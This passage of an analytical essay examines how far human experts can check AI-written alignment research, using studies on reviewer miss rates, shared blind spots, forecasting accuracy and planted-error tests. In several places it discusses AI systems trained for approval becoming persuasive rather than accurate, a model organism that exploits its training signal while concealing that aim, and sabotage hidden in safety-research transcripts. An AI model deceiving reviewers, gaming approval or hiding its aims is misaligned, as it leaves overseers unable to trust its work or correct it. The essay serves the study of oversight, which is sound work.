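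Everyone agrees that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but there is disagreement about whether ordinary training would produce such models. The two experiments suggest that training for approval can make a model more accurate if the judge has enough information to tell right from wrong, but may only make it more persuasive if the judge doesn't. Bowkis and colleagues claim that human judges lack what they need on hard-to-supervise tasks. The flaw that weakens the 2024 study as evidence about ordinary chatbots therefore makes it somewhat more relevant to alignment research. The comparison isn't exact, since a researcher reviewing an alignment paper can read the code and run new experiments, and is much better placed than a judge who has never seen the story.

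### Unfamiliar mistakes and shared mistakes

AI agents may also make mistakes that a human colleague wouldn't. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so information might leak in ways that a reviewer would never think to check.

These examples are plausible, but the paper does not measure whether reviewers miss unfamiliar mistakes more often than familiar ones. Some mistakes are easier to catch because they are strange. An invented dataset, like the one in the Stanford proposal, takes only minutes to expose. Reviewers can also learn to look at file names once they know about the problem.

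Many papers could also contain the same mistake. Suppose ten AI-written papers each report evidence that the next system is safe, and all ten assume the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong, and a reviewer who counts them as ten independent findings will be far too confident. This can happen even if each paper describes its own experiment accurately and states its own uncertainty, because the error arises when someone combines the results.

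Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal a connection among three or more of them. If someone tosses two fair coins and records each result and whether they match, any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. A laboratory could reduce the problem by relying on a few key papers, but someone has to choose them. If an AI agent does, the laboratory has to trust its judgement about which evidence matters.

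The claim that AI-written papers share mistakes also rests mostly on argument. Copies of one model very likely share mistakes, since they have the same weights and training data. But human researchers may share mistakes too, because they learn from each other's papers and favour the same methods. We don't know how much more often mistakes would coincide in AI-written alignment papers than in human-written ones.

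### Too much to read, or too hard to follow

The evidence about volume is better, though it comes from software. At the company where proposed code changes tripled, people reviewed a smaller share of them but didn't later reverse a larger share, so mistakes didn't visibly increase. But a flawed alignment result might be harder to notice later than faulty software.

A single mistake could also spread to many projects if AI agents choose their own measures of success. At present, people usually define the metric and agents try to score better on it. If an agent proposed a flawed metric and reviewers approved it, every later project that used the metric would have the same flaw.

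Finally, some alignment research may be impossible for people to follow. A method for aligning a system far more capable than humans might depend on concepts that no human has, or on patterns that an AI learned from more data than anyone could read. So far this is only an argument about the future. The closest existing case is the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, although James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood it. They could certify it because software had checked every step against an agreed statement. Without such a statement for "this system is safe", reviewers would have to either reject an argument they couldn't follow or take it on trust.

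### Whether judging is easier than producing

Leike has long argued that judging a piece of work is generally easier than producing it. If so, people could supervise AI researchers who are better at research than they are. Many everyday cases support his claim. For example, reviewing a paper takes less time than writing one, and testing a password takes less effort than guessing it.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the claim that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. He thinks the intuition comes from NP, a class of mathematical problems defined, roughly, by having solutions that are easy to check, so it is unsurprising that checking is easier for those problems. His counterexample is a program that eventually stops running. Such a program is easy to write, but no procedure can determine for every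 possible program whether it will stop.

A commenter on the post replied that someone who delegates work can refuse anything that is hard to check. If she asks for a program that stops and receives one she can't understand, she sends it back and asks for a simpler one. Wentworth answered that this is less promising when somebody may be searching for cases that fool the checker. Training for approval can have a similar effect even if nobody intends to fool the checker, because it favours work that looks obviously right to them.

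They also disagreed about how much a reviewer has to catch. Wentworth argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to find every problem. The commenter thought a meaningful chance of catching a problem is enough for delegating work to AI. That seems right for a long series of small tasks, where a laboratory can learn from the mistakes it catches and improve the system. That chance is much less reassuring for a single safety assessment, where one missed mistake could lead the laboratory to deploy a dangerous system.

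The commenter's best point was that people can usually recognise a flaw once somebody shows it to them. The commenter had looked at entries in a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly after someone pointed it out. Wentworth objected that people wouldn't notice flaws they can't recognise even when shown, so the fact that they haven't come across any is little evidence against them. The commenter suggested looking at cases where the truth can be checked, such as computer security, where a person who claims to have found a hole can prove it by breaking in.

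A safety assessment needs more than this, because it has to establish that no serious flaw remains. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) distinguishes demonstrating what a system can do from demonstrating what nobody can make it do. One example can prove that a model is able to deceive people, but no number of honest answers proves that it never will. Leike's reply therefore works for crisp tasks and for confirming a suspected flaw, but it doesn't refute the premise that experts misjudge what the proxies show.

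### Empirical and conceptual research

A second reply is that researchers can test much alignment work by experiment instead of relying on a reader's opinion of it. Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* develops this reply by sorting research according to how people can evaluate it.

In the simplest kind, which he calls "number-go-up", people check whether a metric improved, such as how often a model cheats on tests. In "normal science", people also ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether an interpretation fits the data, and they can test that interpretation with further experiments or formal methods. One of his examples is the finding that training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave in other ways. The remaining kind is conceptual research, where people evaluate an idea by thinking and arguing about it, because no experiment or proof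 is available when they need the answer. Overall safety strategies and accounts of how AI might become dangerous are often of this kind.

The categories depend on how people check the work, not on how original it is. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

He is fairly optimistic about automating the empirical part of alignment research, because people have a good record of evaluating normal science, and alignment researchers can inspect a model's internals and repeat experiments at computer speed. AI systems could then do a great deal of empirical work on better ways to evaluate the conceptual part, where he thinks the human record is much weaker. He also aims for research as good as that of the best human experts, a more modest goal than judging a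 superintelligence, and is cautiously optimistic that this won't require major conceptual advances.

Normal science isn't crisp, though, and Carlsmith differs from Bowkis and colleagues over how far to trust expert judgement there. He relies on the record of whole fields over decades, in which researchers made many mistakes and later corrected them. But a laboratory deciding on a deployment next month depends on how reliable today's reviewers are. Carlsmith himself says that a critical flaw in a safety case, unlike a failed training run, may leave no second chance. He also accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk.

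Researchers also don't always repeat each other's work when they could. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) give a good example of doing so in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They rebuilt a model that exploits flaws in its training signal while concealing this aim, and released it with its data so that others can test methods for exposing such aims. But the replication isn't independent, because they also ran the original exercise, in which four teams investigated the model.

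Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample this small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. The method also misses replications done after a paper is published, since the paper can't cite them. Still, the result suggests that most alignment papers are published before anyone outside the team has tested their main claim.

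Repeating an experiment is a good way to catch bugs, invented results and flukes, which are real problems in AI-written work. But it doesn't test the premise that a small model is a good proxy for a much more capable one. If ten laboratories confirm that a method makes the small model more honest, they still have to judge what this implies about the more capable one.

### Human research has the same faults

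Human alignment researchers study the same proxies, share assumptions and sometimes write papers to please reviewers, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. Their premises about proxies, expert judgement and late discovery also apply to human research, so a laboratory can't avoid the problem by leaving alignment research to people.

Carlsmith considers the related objection that if people could solve alignment without AI, they must be able to recognise good alignment research, and so should also recognise it when it comes from an AI of similar ability. He replies that readers of human research usually know something about how it was produced. A reviewer generally has good reason to believe that a colleague was trying to get the right answer, so she mainly has to look for honest mistakes. She has less reason to believe this of an AI trained for approval.

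He compares this to a detective who believes a detailed and consistent alibi, partly because an ordinary suspect would find it hard to invent one. The same alibi would be weaker evidence if the suspect could easily invent it. Similarly, a well-argued paper is less reassuring if its author can argue well for almost any conclusion.

Given this reply, the comparison between AI and human research is the weakest part of the argument. It rests on one disputed human study, some evidence from software about volume, and several plausible but untested arguments. If AI mistakes turn out to be no harder to see than human ones, AI would still reproduce the existing problems of alignment research at a faster pace, but expert review of each paper would be no less reliable.

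### Using AI to find the mistakes

AI systems can also look for errors, for instance by writing critiques or debating each other in front of a human judge. If people recognise flaws once someone points them out, these methods weaken the premise that mistakes in AI-written work will stay hidden. They should help most with errors inside a single paper.

Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles to using such methods on a whole safety assessment. First, splitting the assessment into smaller questions leaves some that still require judgement, such as how relevant one experiment is to the next system. They accept that splitting helps whenever the smaller questions are easier to judge than the original, but call it an open question how often this is true in alignment. Second, someone must combine the answers. Existing methods, including debate, work best when the parts form a logical argument, and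 have no good way to combine uncertain answers that may all depend on the same assumption.

Carlsmith similarly doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could judge new research in string theory, even if AI systems divided up the work and debated it for them. Specialists might face the same difficulty with research far beyond their own level. He is much more optimistic about evaluating research at the level of the best human experts, which is all his plan requires at first.

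Another approach is to train an AI on questions that people can check and hope that it also does well on those they can't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the results of alignment experiments, since the same understanding might help it predict whether a new system will scheme after deployment. People can score predictions about an experiment as soon as it ends, but it isn't safe to deploy a system and wait to see whether it schemes, so they can't directly measure whether the skill carried over. If existing honesty tests don't measure honesty, a model could learn to predict their results perfectly and still be wrong about which systems are honest.

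## How much an expert check is worth on an alignment prediction

A prediction about the result of an honesty test is easier to check than a claim about whether the test measures honesty. Suppose an AI proposes a method for training a language model to be more honest. Researchers already have a probe that flags answers as dishonest based on the model's internal activity. The AI makes three predictions about the method, and an expert reviews each one.

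| Kind of prediction | The AI's claim | What the reviewer can inspect | What would show her wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of an experiment | After training, the probe will flag 10% of answers instead of 30% | The method, the code and the results of similar experiments | The result, within days |
| Meaning of a result | The drop means that the model has become more honest | How researchers built the probe, and how it responds to lies they know about | A known lie that the probe doesn't flag, or a better measure of honesty |
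| Behaviour of a future system | A much more capable model, trained the same way, won't deceive people when it could do serious harm | The argument, and evidence from weaker models | The finished system's behaviour, possibly after the harm |

### Results of experiments

Researchers can settle the claim about the 10% by running the experiment, so the reviewer's opinion matters mainly for deciding what to run first. The most direct evidence on the accuracy of alignment experts also comes from predictions that an experiment can settle. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues asked three or four researchers per experiment to predict the main results of six new AI safety experiments (*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, 2026). Weighted by importance, 39.8% of their answers were fully right, 27.6% partly right and 32.6% wrong. Ten leading AI models did about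 as well, with 34% to 47% fully right.

The study covered only six experiments, and most of the forecasters worked at one organisation, Redwood Research. They also made their own forecasts instead of checking an AI's, so the study gives no miss rate. But the results fit the earlier finding that panels of specialists couldn't pick the better of two research ideas. A reviewer who has only read the plan of an alignment experiment probably can't say much about how it will turn out.

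An expert may still know which results she can't predict. In *SciPredict* (2026), experts in the natural sciences predicted about 20% of experimental results correctly. They were right 80% of the time on the questions they rated most predictable and 5% of the time on those they rated least predictable. If alignment experts know their limits equally well, a laboratory could rely on their confident forecasts and run the experiments they are unsure about.

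AI systems are themselves becoming useful forecasters of such results. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five models predict how 269 changes would affect scores on ordinary machine-learning tasks, such as estimating taxi fares. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results ($R^2$ = 0.49). An expert who overruled it on a hunch could easily make the forecasts worse.

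Scaling up a model's predictions because it underestimates large changes can make them less accurate. Bansal and colleagues found that every model underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. However, the reported slope and $R^2$ imply that the real changes were on average only about 0.8 times the predicted ones (0.49 / 0.61), so a reviewer should scale its predictions down slightly. Both patterns occur because the predictions are noisy. The largest real changes include many that the model underrated, while its largest predictions include many that it overrated.

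### What a result means

To judge whether the drop in flagged answers means more honesty, the reviewer can try the probe on answers known to be lies. If the probe misses them, the AI's interpretation becomes doubtful. Even if it catches them all, the interpretation could still be wrong, because the lies that matter may be of another kind. Wen and colleagues found, for instance, that a method of detecting planted flaws hardly worked on errors that came from training for approval.

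A real improvement on one benchmark may also not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues had AI agents train a model to resist prompt injection, which is when someone hides instructions in text the model processes. When the agents could see scores from only one benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, where the negative figure means the model got worse. A reviewer who reran only the first benchmark would have confirmed the improvement but overestimated how well the model resisted prompt injection in general.

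Two findings from other fields probably apply to interpretations of alignment results. Experts supported Kosmos's interpretations less often than its data analyses, which is a reason to start with less confidence in an AI's interpretation of a result than in its data analysis. Reviewers are also likely to anchor on the AI's interpretation. One who has just read that the model "became more honest" may not think of other reasons for the probe's signal to drop. The size of either effect in alignment research is unknown.

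### Systems that nobody has built

A reviewer checking a prediction about a more capable model has only an argument and results from weaker models. She can't find out whether she was right until somebody builds the more capable model, so until then she can't learn from her mistakes and nobody can calculate her miss rate. Pathologists and radiologists can sometimes find out within weeks whether they were right.

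For alignment predictions too, evidence from other fields shows only which way people tend to err, such as moving too far towards an answer they have seen or preferring an appealing idea to one that works. Those fields' estimates of how many minutes of checking are worthwhile don't apply, because nobody knows how long it takes to find an error in an argument about alignment, or whether reviewers can find it at all.

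Specialists' opinions are available, but nobody can score them yet. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* tabulates how far eight members of one alignment team agreed with a list of arguments that advanced AI will end in disaster, but it may be years before anyone can say which members were right.

### Why more reviewers may add little

If one expert's approval is weak evidence, a laboratory might ask five experts to check a claim. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of an AI's claims are correct, that reviewers always accept correct claims, and that each reviewer accepts half of the wrong ones. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, each acceptance doubles the odds that a claim is correct, by Bayes' rule. Five acceptances therefore raise the odds from 4:1 to 128:1, a probability of about 99%.

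Now suppose that 40% of the wrong claims fall in a shared blind spot, a kind of error that all available reviewers miss, and that each reviewer misses one in six of the rest. Each one still misses half of the wrong claims, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5. Anyone who tested the reviewers one at a time would see no difference. But if $n$ reviewers accept a claim, the probability that it is correct is now

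$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2 \times \left(0.4 + 0.6 \times (1/6)^n\right)}$$

| Reviewers who all accept the claim | Confidence if their mistakes are independent | Confidence with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 97.0% | 90.9% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 90.9% |

With the blind spot, the second reviewer adds less than two percentage points of confidence, and each later reviewer adds almost nothing. The odds that a claim is correct cannot exceed the prior odds divided by the share of wrong claims in the blind spot, here 4 / 0.4 = 10 to 1. For a large panel to reach 99% confidence, the blind spot could contain at most about 4% of the wrong claims.

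Agreement between the reviewers can make this worse, because it looks like a good sign. Out of 1,000 claims, two reviewers with independent mistakes would give the same verdict on 900, and two with the shared blind spot on about 967. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_a$ is how often two reviewers agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0.44 for the independent pair and 0.81 for the pair with the blind spot, so the less trustworthy pair scores higher. The Unjournal's *Unjournal data update*, which discusses how consistently experts evaluate research papers, also points out that evaluators will agree if they track the truth, share a prejudice, or misread a paper in the same way.

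A different kind of check is worth more than another reviewer with the same blind spot. Of the 880 claims that all five reviewers accepted, about 80 are wrong, and nearly all of those are in the shared blind spot. An experiment that exposed half of the 80 would raise confidence in the remaining claims to about 95%, which no number of additional reviewers with that blind spot could do.

Reviewers with other training might also help. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, most respondents were unfamiliar with basic safety ideas such as instrumental convergence (the claim that systems with very different goals would tend to seek similar means, such as resources). The safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, knew those ideas well but were less familiar with some machine-learning concepts. A panel drawn from both groups might miss fewer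 kinds of error than one drawn from a single group. But it could also include people who don't know enough about the claim to check it, so a more varied panel isn't necessarily better.

Nobody has measured how large the shared blind spot is among alignment researchers, so the 40% is only an example. But the reasons errors in AI-written alignment research may stay hidden are also reasons to doubt that the blind spot is close to zero.

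### AI agents and human researchers on the same benchmarks

How much reviewers miss matters less if benchmarks determine whether a method works. In their August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues chose three to five benchmarks in advance for each of the ten failures, which include deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents tried to improve scores on those benchmarks, and the scores determined whether a method succeeded, so a reviewer's opinion could not change the result from failure to success.

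For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on one of the failures. The participants had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They could use AI assistants to search for papers and write up the idea, but the concept had to be their own. Chen's team then implemented each idea, trained the model with it three times and scored it on the agents' benchmarks.

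The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. The score is a geometric mean, so a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero, even if it closes 80% of the gap on another and 60% on a third.

That rule disadvantages people who can't see their scores. The agents got results after every attempt and could fix weaknesses, while the researchers submitted each idea once. The agents' figure for each failure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the human figure is the best of about four. Even if both groups' scores had been drawn independently from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. Chen and colleagues say that this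 isn't a direct comparison, and that stronger researchers with more time might have done better.

The agents also started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The two sets of runs performed about equally well. So where a benchmark gave quick feedback, an experienced researcher's suggestion did not measurably improve the agents' results.

These results don't measure how good experts are at checking, because the researchers in the study proposed methods and nobody asked them to judge the agents' methods before the results came in. The study also leaves open whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, whether the methods harmed abilities that nobody measured, and whether agents would do as well on research without a benchmark. People still had to choose the benchmarks, and the prompt-injection result shows how much that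 choice matters.

### How far alignment experts agree

No published study appears to have measured how much alignment experts agree on research proposals or papers in their field, but results from other fields are a rough guide. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 AI-written research proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), individual reviewers' rankings of scientific proposals correlated at 0.61 with their panel's ranking.

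The two experts' scores for the 50 proposals have a correlation of 0.56, which limits how accurate the experts can be. If they are equally accurate and make independent errors, each expert's scores have a correlation of about 0.75 (the square root of 0.56) with the proposals' true quality. If they share some errors, that correlation is lower.

The evidence about arguments in conceptual research is better. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected short texts defending positions on topics including AI safety, decision theory and ethics, and rated critiques of those texts on scales from 0 to 1. They rated arguments rather than conclusions because people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree that an objection to it is strong.

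In a test on 52 critiques, four people rated all of them and two others rated some, without seeing each other's ratings. The raters then spent seven to eight hours in meetings about their disagreements, with instructions not to change a rating just because others had rated differently. On a combined measure, each person's ratings differed from the group's final average by an average of 0.08 to 0.13 before the meetings and 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards.

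Most of the large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail, and discussion settled nearly all of them, leaving three. One was over a critique of the view that poverty doesn't reduce freedom. The critique used the example of whether someone born without legs is less free to walk than someone whose government removed their legs. The raters' overall scores depended on how convincing they found this example, with one giving 0.35 and the others between 0.70 and 0.78.

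Much of the improvement may not have needed a meeting. Emery Cooper, the main rater, rechecked most of her ratings before the discussion, which reduced their distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult ratings by AI models during the recheck, but these seemed to help much less than the recheck itself. A laboratory that can't afford a panel could ask its reviewer to recheck a claim on another day.

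The raters' agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't establish accuracy. The final average can be wrong, and it includes each rater's own score, which pulls it towards her. The four main raters also built the dataset together and may share assumptions that an outsider would question. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026) that the dataset had 1,461 critiques by August 2026, and Cooper had rated all but 16 of them. Epoch AI gives an estimated ceiling of about 0.85 for the correlation between a model's scores and these ratings. That ceiling reflects how much the raters differ from each other, so it would not reveal a mistake they all make.

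### Tests with known answers

To measure a reviewer's accuracy, researchers need claims whose truth someone else knows but the reviewer doesn't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest several sources of such claims. They mostly want to test AI agents and methods of supervising them, but the same claims would work for testing human reviewers.

One source of test cases is finished but unpublished research. Reviewers read an AI's prediction of the result, decide whether to accept it, and are scored once the researchers reveal what they found. This measures both the miss rate and the false alarm rate on real research questions. A study of agent-written papers has already used unpublished research, but the original researchers did the grading, so it tested the agents and not the people checking them.

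Chen and colleagues may already have the material for a large test of this kind. Their agents described each of 1,601 methods in a short paper before training the model, and a program locked the text against later changes. Researchers could show experts pairs of these papers and ask which method scored higher. They would need about 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an expert who is right 60% of the time from one who guesses. In the earlier test of research ideas, specialists judged 45 pairs.

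Finished results are unavoidably biased toward questions that someone was able to answer. An expert who does well on questions that took a few weeks to answer may do worse on a safety assessment.

Researchers can test reviewers on longer and less tidy work by planting errors in it. They put a known flaw into a sound analysis and give it to some reviewers, while others get the original. They need the originals because a reviewer who objects to everything would find every flaw. Shenoy and colleagues report that about half of the flaws planted in AI safety research were not found by any human reviewer.

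Such a test can also estimate the size of a shared blind spot if several people review each flawed analysis. Suppose five reviewers each miss half of 50 planted flaws. If their mistakes are independent, all five should miss about two of the same flaws. With the 40% blind spot above, they would all miss about 20. They might all miss some flaws because those flaws are hard to find, but adding reviewers of the same kind wouldn't help much with those either.

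Planted errors can only test whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought to plant. If the whole field overlooks a kind of mistake, the person planting errors will probably overlook it too, and the test will overstate how good the reviewers are.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose questions that experts can settle but non-experts can't. A non-expert judging an AI's answer to such a question is in a position similar to that of an expert judging an AI that knows more than she does. Researchers can give some non-experts a debate or an AI-written critique, give others no help, and compare both groups' judgments with the experts' answers. This is probably the best available way to test supervision methods before people have to depend on them. But the test treats the experts' answers as correct, so it can't reveal errors that the experts share. A method that helps a student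 judge as well as a specialist also may not be enough for a specialist judging a much more capable AI.

### What a reviewer can add without knowing the answer

A reviewer who can't predict whether a more capable model will be honest can still improve the decision about it by writing down the assumptions in the AI's argument. Suppose the AI is 95% sure that the next model will be honest because the probe stopped detecting dishonesty in the current one. This assumes the probe will still work on a more capable model. If the reviewer thinks there is a 70% chance that it will, and a 50% chance that the model will be honest if the probe fails, the probability of honesty falls to about 82% (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5). Her 70% is only a judgement, but writing it down lets other people challenge it.

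She can also look for counterexamples. One confirmed lie that the probe fails to flag refutes the claim that it catches every lie, however good the argument for it. Counterexamples that are only described in words are less decisive. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), language models proposed counterexamples to definitions, and five people judged whether they were valid. Agreement between pairs of raters was low (kappa 0.10 to 0.38). In 96 of the 108 cases where a person and the AI judge disagreed, the AI had accepted a counterexample that the person rejected. A reviewer who gets her objections from an AI should therefore check that they work and, if possible, turn them into tests that researchers can run.

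For the probe, the reviewer should propose an experiment. Researchers could ask the newly trained model questions they know it can answer correctly, pressure it to lie, and count the false answers. If the probe's flags fell from 30% to 10% but the model lies as often as before, the training has changed what the probe reads without making the model more honest. Researchers could then repeat the test on a series of larger models. If the probe misses more of the known lies as the models grow, the prediction about the next model loses most of its support before anybody builds it. The reviewer should also write down what she expects each experiment to show, so that somebody can score her forecasts.
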